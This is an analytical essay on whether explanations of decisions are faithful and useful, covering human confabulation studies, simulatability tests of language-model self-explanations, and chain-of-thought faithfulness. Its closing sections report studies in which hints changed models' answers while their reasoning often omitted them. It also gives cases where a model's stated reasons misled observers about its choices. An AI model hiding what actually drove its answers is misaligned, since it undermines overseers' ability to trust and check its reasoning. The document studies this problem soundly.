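*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) tries to state exactly what a surrogate must get right. It takes its standard from van Fraassen's philosophy of science, in which a theory must fit everything observable but needn't be true about what can't be observed. For a black box, this means that the surrogate must reproduce every decision observed so far but needn't guarantee anything about unobserved ones. The income explanation would fail because of its 100 mistakes. A list of all 1,000 applicants and their results would pass, but it couldn't predict the next applicant's result, so fitting the record can't be enough by itself.

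*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) instead proposes that researchers choose a set of causal questions about the system and measure a surrogate's error by how far the answers it yields differ from those the system yields. This gives "true enough" a workable meaning that depends on the questions. The income explanation has a small error if the only question is which current applicants the lender will refuse, and a large one if the questions include what would happen after a pay rise. This approach also makes the choice of questions visible, so a farmer or loan applicant can object if the researchers left out theirs.

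Oh and Jin raise a problem that would remain even if a surrogate contained no falsehood about the model. Scientists often train a model on data from nature and then explain the model, hoping to learn how nature works. For this, the model has to predict nature accurately and the explanation has to be faithful to the model. Oh and Jin argue that meeting both requirements, even perfectly, doesn't show that nature works the way the model does, because the first tests only whether outcomes match and the second compares the explanation only with the model.

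Suppose a program trained on centuries of star positions learned to predict them perfectly using Ptolemy's model of a motionless earth and a turning sky. "The program turns the sky around the earth" would be a true explanation of the program, but "the sky turns around the earth" would still be false. Oh and Jin do not object to a navigator relying on the predictions. They also allow that an explanation of a model can suggest a hypothesis about nature, provided that scientists test it with evidence from elsewhere, which a long pendulum would again provide here.

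## Do people's explanations of their own choices meet both conditions?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that a person explaining her own choice often knows no more about what influenced it than an outsider would, even though she made the choice herself. Her position would then be similar to that of an analyst who fits a surrogate model to someone else's decisions.

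In their best-known study, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned the stockings' position. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

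A shopper who says she chose her pair of stockings for its finer knit is wrong, because no pair had a finer knit than the others. But in an ordinary shop, where stockings differ, a friend could probably use her explanation to predict what she would buy.

In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. The word pairs doubled the rate of expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said things like "My mother uses Tide". For some of them this was probably right. Since the pairs doubled the rate, about half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, but their explanations didn't show which students these were.

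People also cited influences that had made no difference. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

### Observers who guessed the same

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices and feelings by working out what would plausibly make someone choose or feel as they did. If so, an outsider with only a description of the situation should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a fictitious application for a job at a crisis centre. Participants read a long file about the applicant. The researchers varied whether the file described her as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a serious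 car accident. They also varied whether the participant expected to meet her.

The participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of the five things had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how much more they would like someone if they knew she was attractive. Because participants had read different versions of the file, the researchers could also measure the actual average effect of each thing. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

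| What participants rated | Their reports compared with the real effects | Their reports compared with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The participants were right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three ratings, the participants and observers were wrong in much the same way.

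The mistakes that participants and observers shared are better evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's theory than the answers they both got right. Participants may have known from experience that the credentials impressed them, while the observers guessed it from general knowledge. But if both groups made the same mistakes, they probably relied on the same source, as two students probably did if they made the same odd mistakes on an exam.

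The intelligence ratings also show how an explanation can predict behaviour without reporting anything about the speaker. "I thought she was clever because of her grades" helps a listener predict how people will generally rate applicants, because good grades impress most of them. A participant who had skipped the page about grades and admired the applicant's vocabulary could sincerely give the same explanation. Her explanation would be just as useful for predicting other people's ratings, but it would be a poor guide to her own next rating.

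If another participant gave that explanation from general knowledge and the grades really had impressed her, it would be both useful and true. She would still be confabulating as *Stranger than Fiction* defines it, because she didn't know the answer but offered one in good faith instead of admitting that. By this definition, a confabulated reason can be true by luck.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report should count as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This is a sensible test, but their data were too weak to show whether people pass it. Each correlation in the table is based on only five influences. The researchers also compared averages, which can hide what individuals know. Suppose every participant overstated the effect of the spilled coffee by the same amount. The averages would look wrong, but the participants it influenced most would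 still have reported the most influence, so each would have known something about herself that no observer could have guessed. Critics who reanalysed the data from this experiment concluded that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had deliberately looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their participants' reports. They accepted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

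### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking study can't show which shoppers were influenced by position, because about a quarter of them would have picked the pair on the right by chance. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, for some pairs, asked why the participant had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

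The researchers excluded two people who had seen through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly. In the remaining 354 swaps, participants noticed only 46 (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when swaps they identified in interviews afterwards were included. The trick worked about as well when the two faces looked quite different. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap.

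Most participants readily explained a choice they hadn't made. Some of their reasons would have suited either woman, such as a nice face. Other reasons suited only the woman they had turned down. For example, one person who had picked a blonde said he had chosen her for her dark hair. Some participants still described their original choice, for example by praising her smile when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn.

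Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a speaker's confidence or eye for detail to judge whether her reasons are real. Johansson and colleagues remark that, on a radical reading, confabulation could be the norm and truthful explanation what needs proof. The raters' failure doesn't establish this, because they could fail to tell true explanations from confabulated ones even if most explanations were true.

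According to a report on the website of The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too polite to mention them. More recently, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reported evidence, partly from pupil size, that people detect swaps covertly. If that is right, the swap affects people in a way that their explanations don't reflect. According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers have replicated the effect beyond faces, with consumer preferences, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms.

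An older example comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Each half then receives only what appears on the opposite side of the patient's view, and usually only the left half can produce speech. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to pick out matching pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. He explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. But the shovel matched the snowy scene, which the speaking half of his brain had not received. The case shows how easily a person can give a sensible but false reason, though it doesn't show how often people with intact brains do so.

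### When people do know their reasons

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1980 that the accuracy of a report depends on what researchers ask and when. They argued that people can report what they are attending to, or what they just attended to and still remember. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 in her head can say aloud that she is working out 24 × 6 and then 24 × 30, and she will usually be right. If a researcher asks her the next day why she used that method, she may have to guess. Ericsson and Simon therefore preferred to have people think aloud during a task. The shoppers had no reason to attend to the position of the stockings, and the interviewer asked for reasons only after they had chosen.

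A recent defence of introspection, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have confused a decision process with its causes. Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and, whenever she can't see a difference between two pairs, keeps the one she looked at last. If all the pairs look the same to her, she will end up with the one on the far right. "I compared them all, and this was as good as any" would be a true account of what she did, even though she never thought about position. But she would be wrong to deny that position mattered, because she would have taken a different pair if the same ones had been laid out in reverse order.

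The best evidence that people can know their own reasons comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). In two of its studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. Each home had nine listed features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards they said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared their answers with weights estimated from their choices.

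People's choices can reveal how much weight they give each attribute. Suppose one home scores 8 for size and 4 for quiet, and another scores 5 for size and 8 for quiet. Someone who counts size twice as heavily as quiet gives the first home 20 points and the second 18, so she chooses the first. Someone who counts them equally gives the homes 12 and 13 points, so she chooses the second. One choice leaves a wide range of possible weights, which 100 choices would narrow considerably.

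The average correlation between a person's stated and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in the other. It was 0.57 in a study of real films, where participants had to watch a trailer for one of the films they picked. Around half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were less accurate about how they combined the features, such as whether they weighed them all or took a shortcut. Between 35% and 47% described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

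Earlier studies of this kind had assumed that everyone weighs all the features, but only 40% of these participants did. The researchers think this assumption led earlier studies to misjudge how much people know about their choices. Many decision scientists were still pessimistic about this knowledge. When 147 of them heard a description of the study of homes from Morris and colleagues, they predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

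Morris and colleagues also compared participants with observers, as Nisbett and Wilson had recommended. They showed each observer all the choices that one participant had made, and paid the observers according to how accurately they judged her weights. The participants weren't paid for accuracy, but their reports explained more of the variation in the estimated weights than the observers' reports did, twice as much for homes and five times as much for films. So the participants weren't just applying theories that everyone shares, or inferring their reasons from their choices as an observer would.

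The participants might still have relied on private knowledge that isn't introspection. A woman who has complained about noisy neighbours all her life doesn't need to introspect to know that she cares about quiet. Morris and colleagues found that observers with a similar background to the participant did no better than other observers. This counts against the idea that participants relied on theories shared by similar people, but it doesn't rule out that they relied on knowledge of their own history.

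The estimated weights are also a kind of surrogate model, because the researchers fitted them to the choices. If a person's stated weights match the estimated ones, her explanation would predict her choices well, but she might have made those choices without weighing anything. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people's explanations are interpretable than that they are transparent. But the participants' advantage over observers who saw the same choices suggests that the participants knew something about how they had chosen.

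The study's design favoured accurate reports, because the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose and presented the features in a labelled list. Even so, individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits the researchers measured explained the differences. In a student thesis on food, Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge. Only 12.9% of 471 people correctly named the feature that had mattered most in their choices, and guessing among the nine features would have been right about 11% of the time. But each person made only 27 choices, which is few for estimating the influence of nine features, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in the estimates.

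These findings are easier to reconcile if accuracy depends on how much there was to report. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, link confident confabulation to decisions with only a weak internal basis. Someone choosing between two strangers' faces may have no settled reason for preferring either, but someone who wants a large home usually knows it. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to be right when the real influence was noticeable and plausible, as when a man explains why he dislikes a stranger who walked up and hit him.

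### Can a made-up reason become true?

Suppose a man rents a flat because it is cheap but sincerely tells his friends that he wanted to live near the park. After saying this, he takes up running there, and two years later he turns down a cheaper flat because it is too far from the park. His explanation of the first choice is still false, because he made that choice for the low rent. But the same explanation is true of the second choice, which friends who believed him the first time could have predicted.

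Follow-up work on choice blindness suggests that false beliefs about past choices can influence later ones. Johansson and colleagues mentioned unpublished experiments in which swaps affected people's later choices. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* lists later reports that false feedback changed people's preferences, distorted their memories and shifted their political attitudes. These findings don't yet show that the reasons people gave had any influence. As *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* notes, people tend to like an option more once they have chosen it, even without being tricked. Someone who wrongly believes she chose a face may therefore come to prefer it whatever reason she gave.

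To separate these influences, researchers have to compare people who give reasons with people who don't. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues did this in 2018 with political opinions. They secretly reversed some of people's answers to a questionnaire, then asked one group only to confirm the answers and another to also argue for them. Both groups' attitudes had shifted a week later, but considerably more among those who had argued for the answers.

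Giving reasons can strengthen a new attitude, but the particular reason given may not be what sustains it. Someone who argued for a petrol tax because it would clean the air might come to support the tax without caring any more about the air than before. If clean air had become her real reason, she would also support other ways to reduce pollution more than before, and she would support the tax less if she learned that it made no difference to the air.

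## How is the predictive usefulness of an explanation measured?

Researchers measure what an explanation adds by comparing an observer's predictions with and without it. For example, someone who hears that a voter supports a petrol tax because she wants clean air can predict that she will also support a ban on coal fires. The comparison is needed because he might have predicted this just from knowing that she supports the tax.

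In a *simulation test*, an observer predicts a system's outputs before and after reading an explanation. Researchers compare both sets of predictions with the system's actual outputs, and the increase in accuracy is called the *simulatability gain*. Some tests compare separate groups instead. In the apartment-price experiments, for example, only some participants saw the model's workings. The observer can also be an AI model, which costs far less than a person and can make thousands of predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes helping people achieve their goals from plausibility and faithfulness. A simulation test measures how well an explanation helps with one such goal, prediction.

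The debt adviser's accuracy rose from 0.5 to 0.9 when she heard the income explanation, a gain of 0.4. No explanation could have given her more than 0.5, while an observer who started at 0.9 could have gained at most 0.1. To allow for this, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

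The income explanation scores (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8, so it removed four-fifths of the adviser's mistakes. After the pay rises it scores (0.45 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or −0.1, because she would have done better without it. The full list of postcodes scores 1 both times, and the star-sign explanation scores about 0.

The scale is unstable when the observer already predicts well. If her accuracy falls from 98% to 97%, the normalized gain is −0.5, so researchers need many cases to tell a misleading explanation from chance.

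Researchers also have to decide what the observer should predict. In some tests, the observer predicts the output being explained. In others, the observer already knows that output and predicts what the system will do in a counterfactual case. The first kind of test is simpler, but it has a loophole.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Suppose the lender writes to all 1,000 applicants, and every letter begins "We accepted you because" or "We refused you because" and then gives the applicant's star sign. An adviser who reads the letters will get every decision right from the opening words. The normalized gain is 1, although star signs had nothing to do with the decisions. Researchers call it *leakage* when an explanation reveals the decision in this way.

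Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. They studied language models that answered questions and explained their answers, and used another language model as the observer. To detect leaks, they showed the observer the explanation without the question, and counted the explanation as leaking if the observer could still name the answer. By this measure, about 85% of human-written explanations for a set of common-sense questions leaked, as did about 97% of those for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They don't consider leaking a fault, since a good explanation often mentions what it explains, but they wanted to know whether the rest of the explanation helped.

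Their method separates the leaking explanations from the others, calculates the average gain in each group, and averages the two results, regardless of group size. Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak. In those 90 cases, seeing the explanations raises the observer's correct predictions from 60 to 90, a gain of 0.33. In the other ten, correct predictions fall from six to five, a gain of −0.10. The ordinary gain over all 100 cases is 0.29, but the adjusted score is about 0.12.

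The adjustment changed the results considerably. On the common-sense questions, one model's explanations let the observer predict 92.3% of its answers, slightly better than the 90.1% for explanations written by people. After adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the sentence task, another model's explanations let the observer predict 93.7% of its answers but had an adjusted score of −15.8, because the explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the observer.

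The correction reduces the effect of leaks but doesn't remove it, because a leaking explanation still gives the observer an answer she lacks when she predicts without it. If a few of the lender's letters didn't state the decision, those few would show roughly no gain, but the rest would still show a gain of 0.5. The adjusted score would be about 0.25, even though none of the letters explains the decision.

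Three of the researchers also did the observer model's task for 600 cases. Their judgments of which explanations leaked correlated fairly well with the model's classifications (0.53), but their case-by-case gains correlated only weakly with its gains (0.29). Hase and colleagues also asked online workers to rate the explanations. Whether an explanation gave away the answer was the best predictor of a high rating, and ratings were only weakly related to the adjusted score.

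Counterfactual cases deal with this kind of leak more directly. If the adviser already knows that the lender refused an applicant and has to predict what would happen if he earned more, she learns nothing new from a letter that repeats the refusal.

### Eighteen language models

Mayne and colleagues used counterfactual cases to test how well 18 language models explain their own answers. The models ranged from small open models to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models at the end of 2025. Six of the seven datasets described people by eight to 13 features, from which the models predicted, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The seventh consisted of dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes had failed.

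Each model answered a question and explained its answer. For the six datasets about people, the researchers paired the record in that question with another real record that differed in at most two features, such as the employee's education and time at the company. They preferred real records because changing one feature at a time can produce impossible people, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. They generated the car dilemmas and paired scenarios that had the same kinds of characters in different numbers. They used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each dataset. Five models, four of them also among the 18, served as observers. Given both questions and the model's answer to the first, the observers predicted its answer to the second, with and without the explanation.

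On average, the explanations helped the observers predict each of the 18 models. The smallest effect was for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, where accuracy rose from 65.7% to 69.5%, a normalized gain of 11.0%. The largest was for Gemma 3 4B, where accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%, a normalized gain of 36.5%. Gemma 3 4B is also a small model, but its gain was larger than that of any of the large commercial models. Increasing model size seemed to help only up to a modest size.

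Some of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. An ideal observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an estimated normalized gain of 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% had some other cause.

The averages also hide large differences between topics. The normalized gain was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for the car dilemmas. One model, Gemma 3 12B, scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so an observer would have predicted its choices better by ignoring its explanations.

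Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. Among the ten models whose rates they list, the rate ranged from 5.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 15.1% (Qwen 3 0.6B). The term may be too harsh, because the count includes cases where the observers would also have been wrong without the explanation.

In one of the car dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. An observer who believed the explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to go straight again, but it chose to swerve and kill the men.

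Both choices spared the women, which the explanation didn't mention. Two choices aren't enough to show that GPT-5.2 generally favours women, and it answered each question only once, so it might have switched by chance. But Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes chance less likely.

### Explanations swapped between models

The observers may have predicted better because the models had some information about how they had reached their answers, or because any sensible explanation of the same answer would have helped as much. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models in each family. The table shows the normalized gains, and the last column gives the second figure divided by the first.

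| Family explained | With its own explanations | With other families' explanations | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

So explanations whose writers had no access to the model in question produced about nine-tenths of the gain. The researchers emphasise the remaining tenth, which was statistically reliable in all five families, and consider it evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves.

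One of their examples shows what the extra knowledge might be. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main reason, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed the employee's details to show more education and a longer time at the company, the two models disagreed. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

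A model's explanation can be true of that model even if it predicts another model's decisions equally well, so the swap test doesn't show that nine-tenths of what models write about themselves is generic and tells us nothing true about them. Suppose a second lender buys the same list of postcodes as the first. The first lender's explanation would predict the second's decisions perfectly, and it would be true of them, although the first lender knows nothing about the second. Similarly, models that have learned from much the same text may give similar weight to a patient's chest pain, so that one model's true explanation is also true of another.

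A swapped explanation can also predict well while being false. The analyst who had never seen the lender's list proposed the income explanation, which achieved a normalized gain of 0.8, compared with 1 for the list itself. An outsider's explanation could therefore keep most of the gain either because it is true of both systems or because it cites something that usually accompanies the real reason. The swap test can't be used to distinguish these two cases, but it does show that most of the gain isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

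The remaining tenth is better evidence, though a model could produce it without any record of how it reached a particular answer. A model that generally treats a short time in a job as a warning sign will probably use it when making a prediction and mention it when explaining one. It could therefore describe its own reasons better than another model would by repeating its general opinions. The outsiders were also at a disadvantage because they were explaining their own answers, not trying to infer the other model's reasons. An outsider that had studied hundreds of the other model's answers might have done as well, so this was an easier test than the one Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people.

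Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a bigger difference when they instead swapped the model being predicted. They had GPT-5 mini predict how three small models would answer 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. Reading the reasoning that Llama 3 wrote before its first answer raised the share of Llama's second answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning raised its accuracy for the other two models by an average of 18.2 points.

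One of their examples suggests why so much carried over. A model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The test question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and an observer who had read the reasoning correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. But that fact practically settled the test question, and any careful reader of the passage could have noticed it. So answers can leak in counterfactual tests too, when the explanation contains facts that settle the new question.

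### People and models as observers

An explanation that scores well with a model as the observer may not help people. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both models and people as observers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. They then repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation included.

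The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%. With 700 questions, that is about 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. An explanation that leaves people about as accurate as before but much more confident may do harm, because they will be less inclined to check.

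Hong and Roth also asked the volunteers to write down how they made their predictions. The volunteers tended to predict correctly when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the follow-up question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

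The explanations seemed to help the models that served as observers much more than they helped the volunteers. They raised the stronger model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average and the weaker one's by about 30. These averages cover explanations from three models, while the volunteers' results cover only GPT-4's, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The weaker observer's gain may also be inflated. On one type of question, it was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, below the 50% expected from chance. It could probably decline to guess, and if so, some of its gain came from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the model observer made the same prediction as the volunteers only about 60% of the time.

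Model observers have another weakness, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) calls a shortcut. An observer may do the task itself and assume that the other system would give the same answer. The researchers tested this with programs that classify text, such as one that sorts short biographies by occupation. They chose cases so that the program had been wrong on half of them. An observer that always gave the correct answer to the task would therefore score only 50%.

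Observers that knew only the task and the category names scored above 70% on several datasets, without seeing any explanation or any example of what the programs did. To score that high, they must have shared at least 40% of the programs' mistakes. Adding explanations generally changed little. One method explained the "dentist" category with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. When the program had to choose between dentists, physicians and surgeons, both methods scored 71.2%.

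An earlier study had tried to prevent the shortcut by replacing the categories' names with labels such as "Class 0". Poché and colleagues got around this with an explanation that matched each label to its name and contained nothing else about how the program worked. It beat every real method. They recommend including an empty explanation like this in such tests, along with more cases where the program makes mistakes. Their observers were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

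This shortcut can't account for Mayne and colleagues' positive results. An observer that ignored the explanations would have made much the same predictions with and without them, so its gain would have been close to zero. The shortcut is more likely to make a good explanation look useless, or to make good and bad ones look equal. Observers that predicted the correct answer would also have done poorly on these questions, because Qwen 3 32B was right only 55% of the time on the six datasets that had correct answers. Without any explanation, the observers predicted 71% of its answers over all seven datasets, which may be because they tend to make mistakes similar to Qwen's.

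The observer's ability affects the score even when the observer uses the explanation. In the same study, the three weaker observers gained 11 or 12 percentage points and the two stronger ones gained about five. Normalizing reduces this difference, with normalized gains of about a third for the weaker observers and just under a quarter for the stronger ones.

All five observers also overestimated how often the model would change its answer. When the model kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a change between 17% and 39% of the time without explanations, and between 12% and 20% with them. A warning to expect fewer changes might have produced some of the same improvement.

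### The choice of test cases

A researcher who tested the income explanation on an equal mixture of applications from before and after the pay rises would find an accuracy of 67.5% and a normalized gain of 0.35. Other mixtures would give gains from −0.1 to 0.8, so the score means little unless the test cases resemble the ones the recipient wants to predict.

An explanation is usually more helpful for cases close to the original. When Mayne and colleagues let the second record differ in up to three or five features instead of one, the normalized gain for Qwen 3 32B fell each time. If the new case is too different, the observer needs to know things that the explanation was never meant to cover. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a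 pea weighs one. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs, so a wrong prediction would be little evidence about the first explanation.

Test cases can also be too easy. Some of Hong and Roth's follow-up questions were so close to the original that volunteers did well just by predicting the same answer, so explanations had little room to improve their accuracy. When the follow-up question replaced a word such as "all" with "some", volunteers were right 82% of the time without explanations, and explanations raised this by two points. When it contradicted an assumption in the original question, they were right only 36% of the time, and explanations raised this by four points. On follow-up questions written by GPT-3.5, explanations lowered accuracy by two points.

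The best form of explanation depends on the test. In the Wikipedia experiment, reasoning that a model wrote before answering raised the observer's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while a justification written afterwards raised it by only three to four points. In the experiment with yes-or-no questions, the two were about equally useful to the model observers. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' short explanations worked better than the reasoning the models had written before answering, which was more than five times as long. The results may differ because the Wikipedia reasoning contained facts about the passage that also helped with the next question, while long reasoning about one patient contains little information about the next.

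The ranking of models can also depend on what observers know at the start. Qwen 3 0.6B had the lowest gain of all 18 models when observers already knew its first answer, but the highest gain in the Qwen family when Mayne and colleagues measured the improvement over observers who hadn't seen that answer. The model gave nearly the same answer to every question, so seeing one answer was enough to predict most of the others.

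## How can one check that an explanation is true of the process it describes?

Reading an explanation won't show whether it is true of the process behind a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility partly for this reason. They argue that when people rate explanations, the ratings measure only how convincing the explanations are, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge their truth wouldn't need them. Comparing a model's explanations with the reasons people would give doesn't show whether they are true either, because the model may have reached the right answer in a strange way, and its wrong answers need explaining too.

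Showing that explanations help users doesn't show that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of the question. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Suppose it answers 100 quiz questions and gets 70 right. A user who distrusts answers with highlighted punctuation will accept the 70 right answers and reject the 30 wrong ones. The highlights help her judge the answers, but they don't show which words the system relied on.

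### What outputs can show

Many tests of faithfulness depend on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the *model assumption*, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Two models that reason in the same way from the same information should make the same predictions, but models that reason differently can also make the same predictions. The security robot and the guard's squaring rule were one example. Jacovi and Goldberg cite another, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained neural networks to mimic another model's predictions while giving different explanations of them.

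Outputs can therefore refute an explanation more easily than they can confirm it. If the lender refuses even one well-paid applicant, it can't be refusing people only for low income.

To get further, a researcher has to change something and see whether the consequences are the ones the explanation implies.

### Changing the factor cited

If "refused for your postcode" is true, the lender should accept the same application from an unlisted postcode. When the input is text, researchers can delete words instead. Suppose a program is 90% confident that a film review is favourable, and its explanation highlights the word "superb". A researcher deletes "superb" and the confidence falls to 40%. When she restores it and deletes everything else, the confidence is 85%. The first result shows that the rest of the review couldn't make up for losing the word, and the second shows that the word was nearly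 enough by itself. Researchers call these two measures *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*.

A true explanation can fail such a test if a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a landlord rejects anyone who has a pet or smokes, and checks for pets first. If he tells a smoker with a dog, "I rejected you because of your dog," that is true, since he never checked whether she smokes. But if she gave the dog away and applied again, he would still reject her because she smokes.

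A false explanation can also pass, because the test shows that the decision depended on a word but not how. If a review calls a film "not bad", deleting "not" will probably make the program less confident that the review is favourable. An explanation that marked "not" as a word of praise would therefore pass, although the program may treat the word as reversing whatever follows it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that highlighting words in this way assumes that each part of the input contributes independently, and here the parts don't.

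### Planting an influence

Changing the factors that an explanation cites won't reveal the ones it leaves out. To look for omissions, researchers can introduce an influence themselves and check whether the explanation mentions it, much as Nisbett and Wilson did with the position of the stockings.

With language models, the explanation is usually the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers but didn't appear in the reasoning.

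In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues used a similar design to test models trained to reason at length. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint had influenced the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

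Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with publicly released weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs that included one. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for those that invited the model to agree with someone.

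A simple keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this gap to mean that models recognise the hint's influence internally and suppress it in what they tell the user. Another possibility is that final answers are short and leave most things out. A keyword search also can't distinguish mentioning a hint from admitting to having followed it. More careful methods also give different results. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

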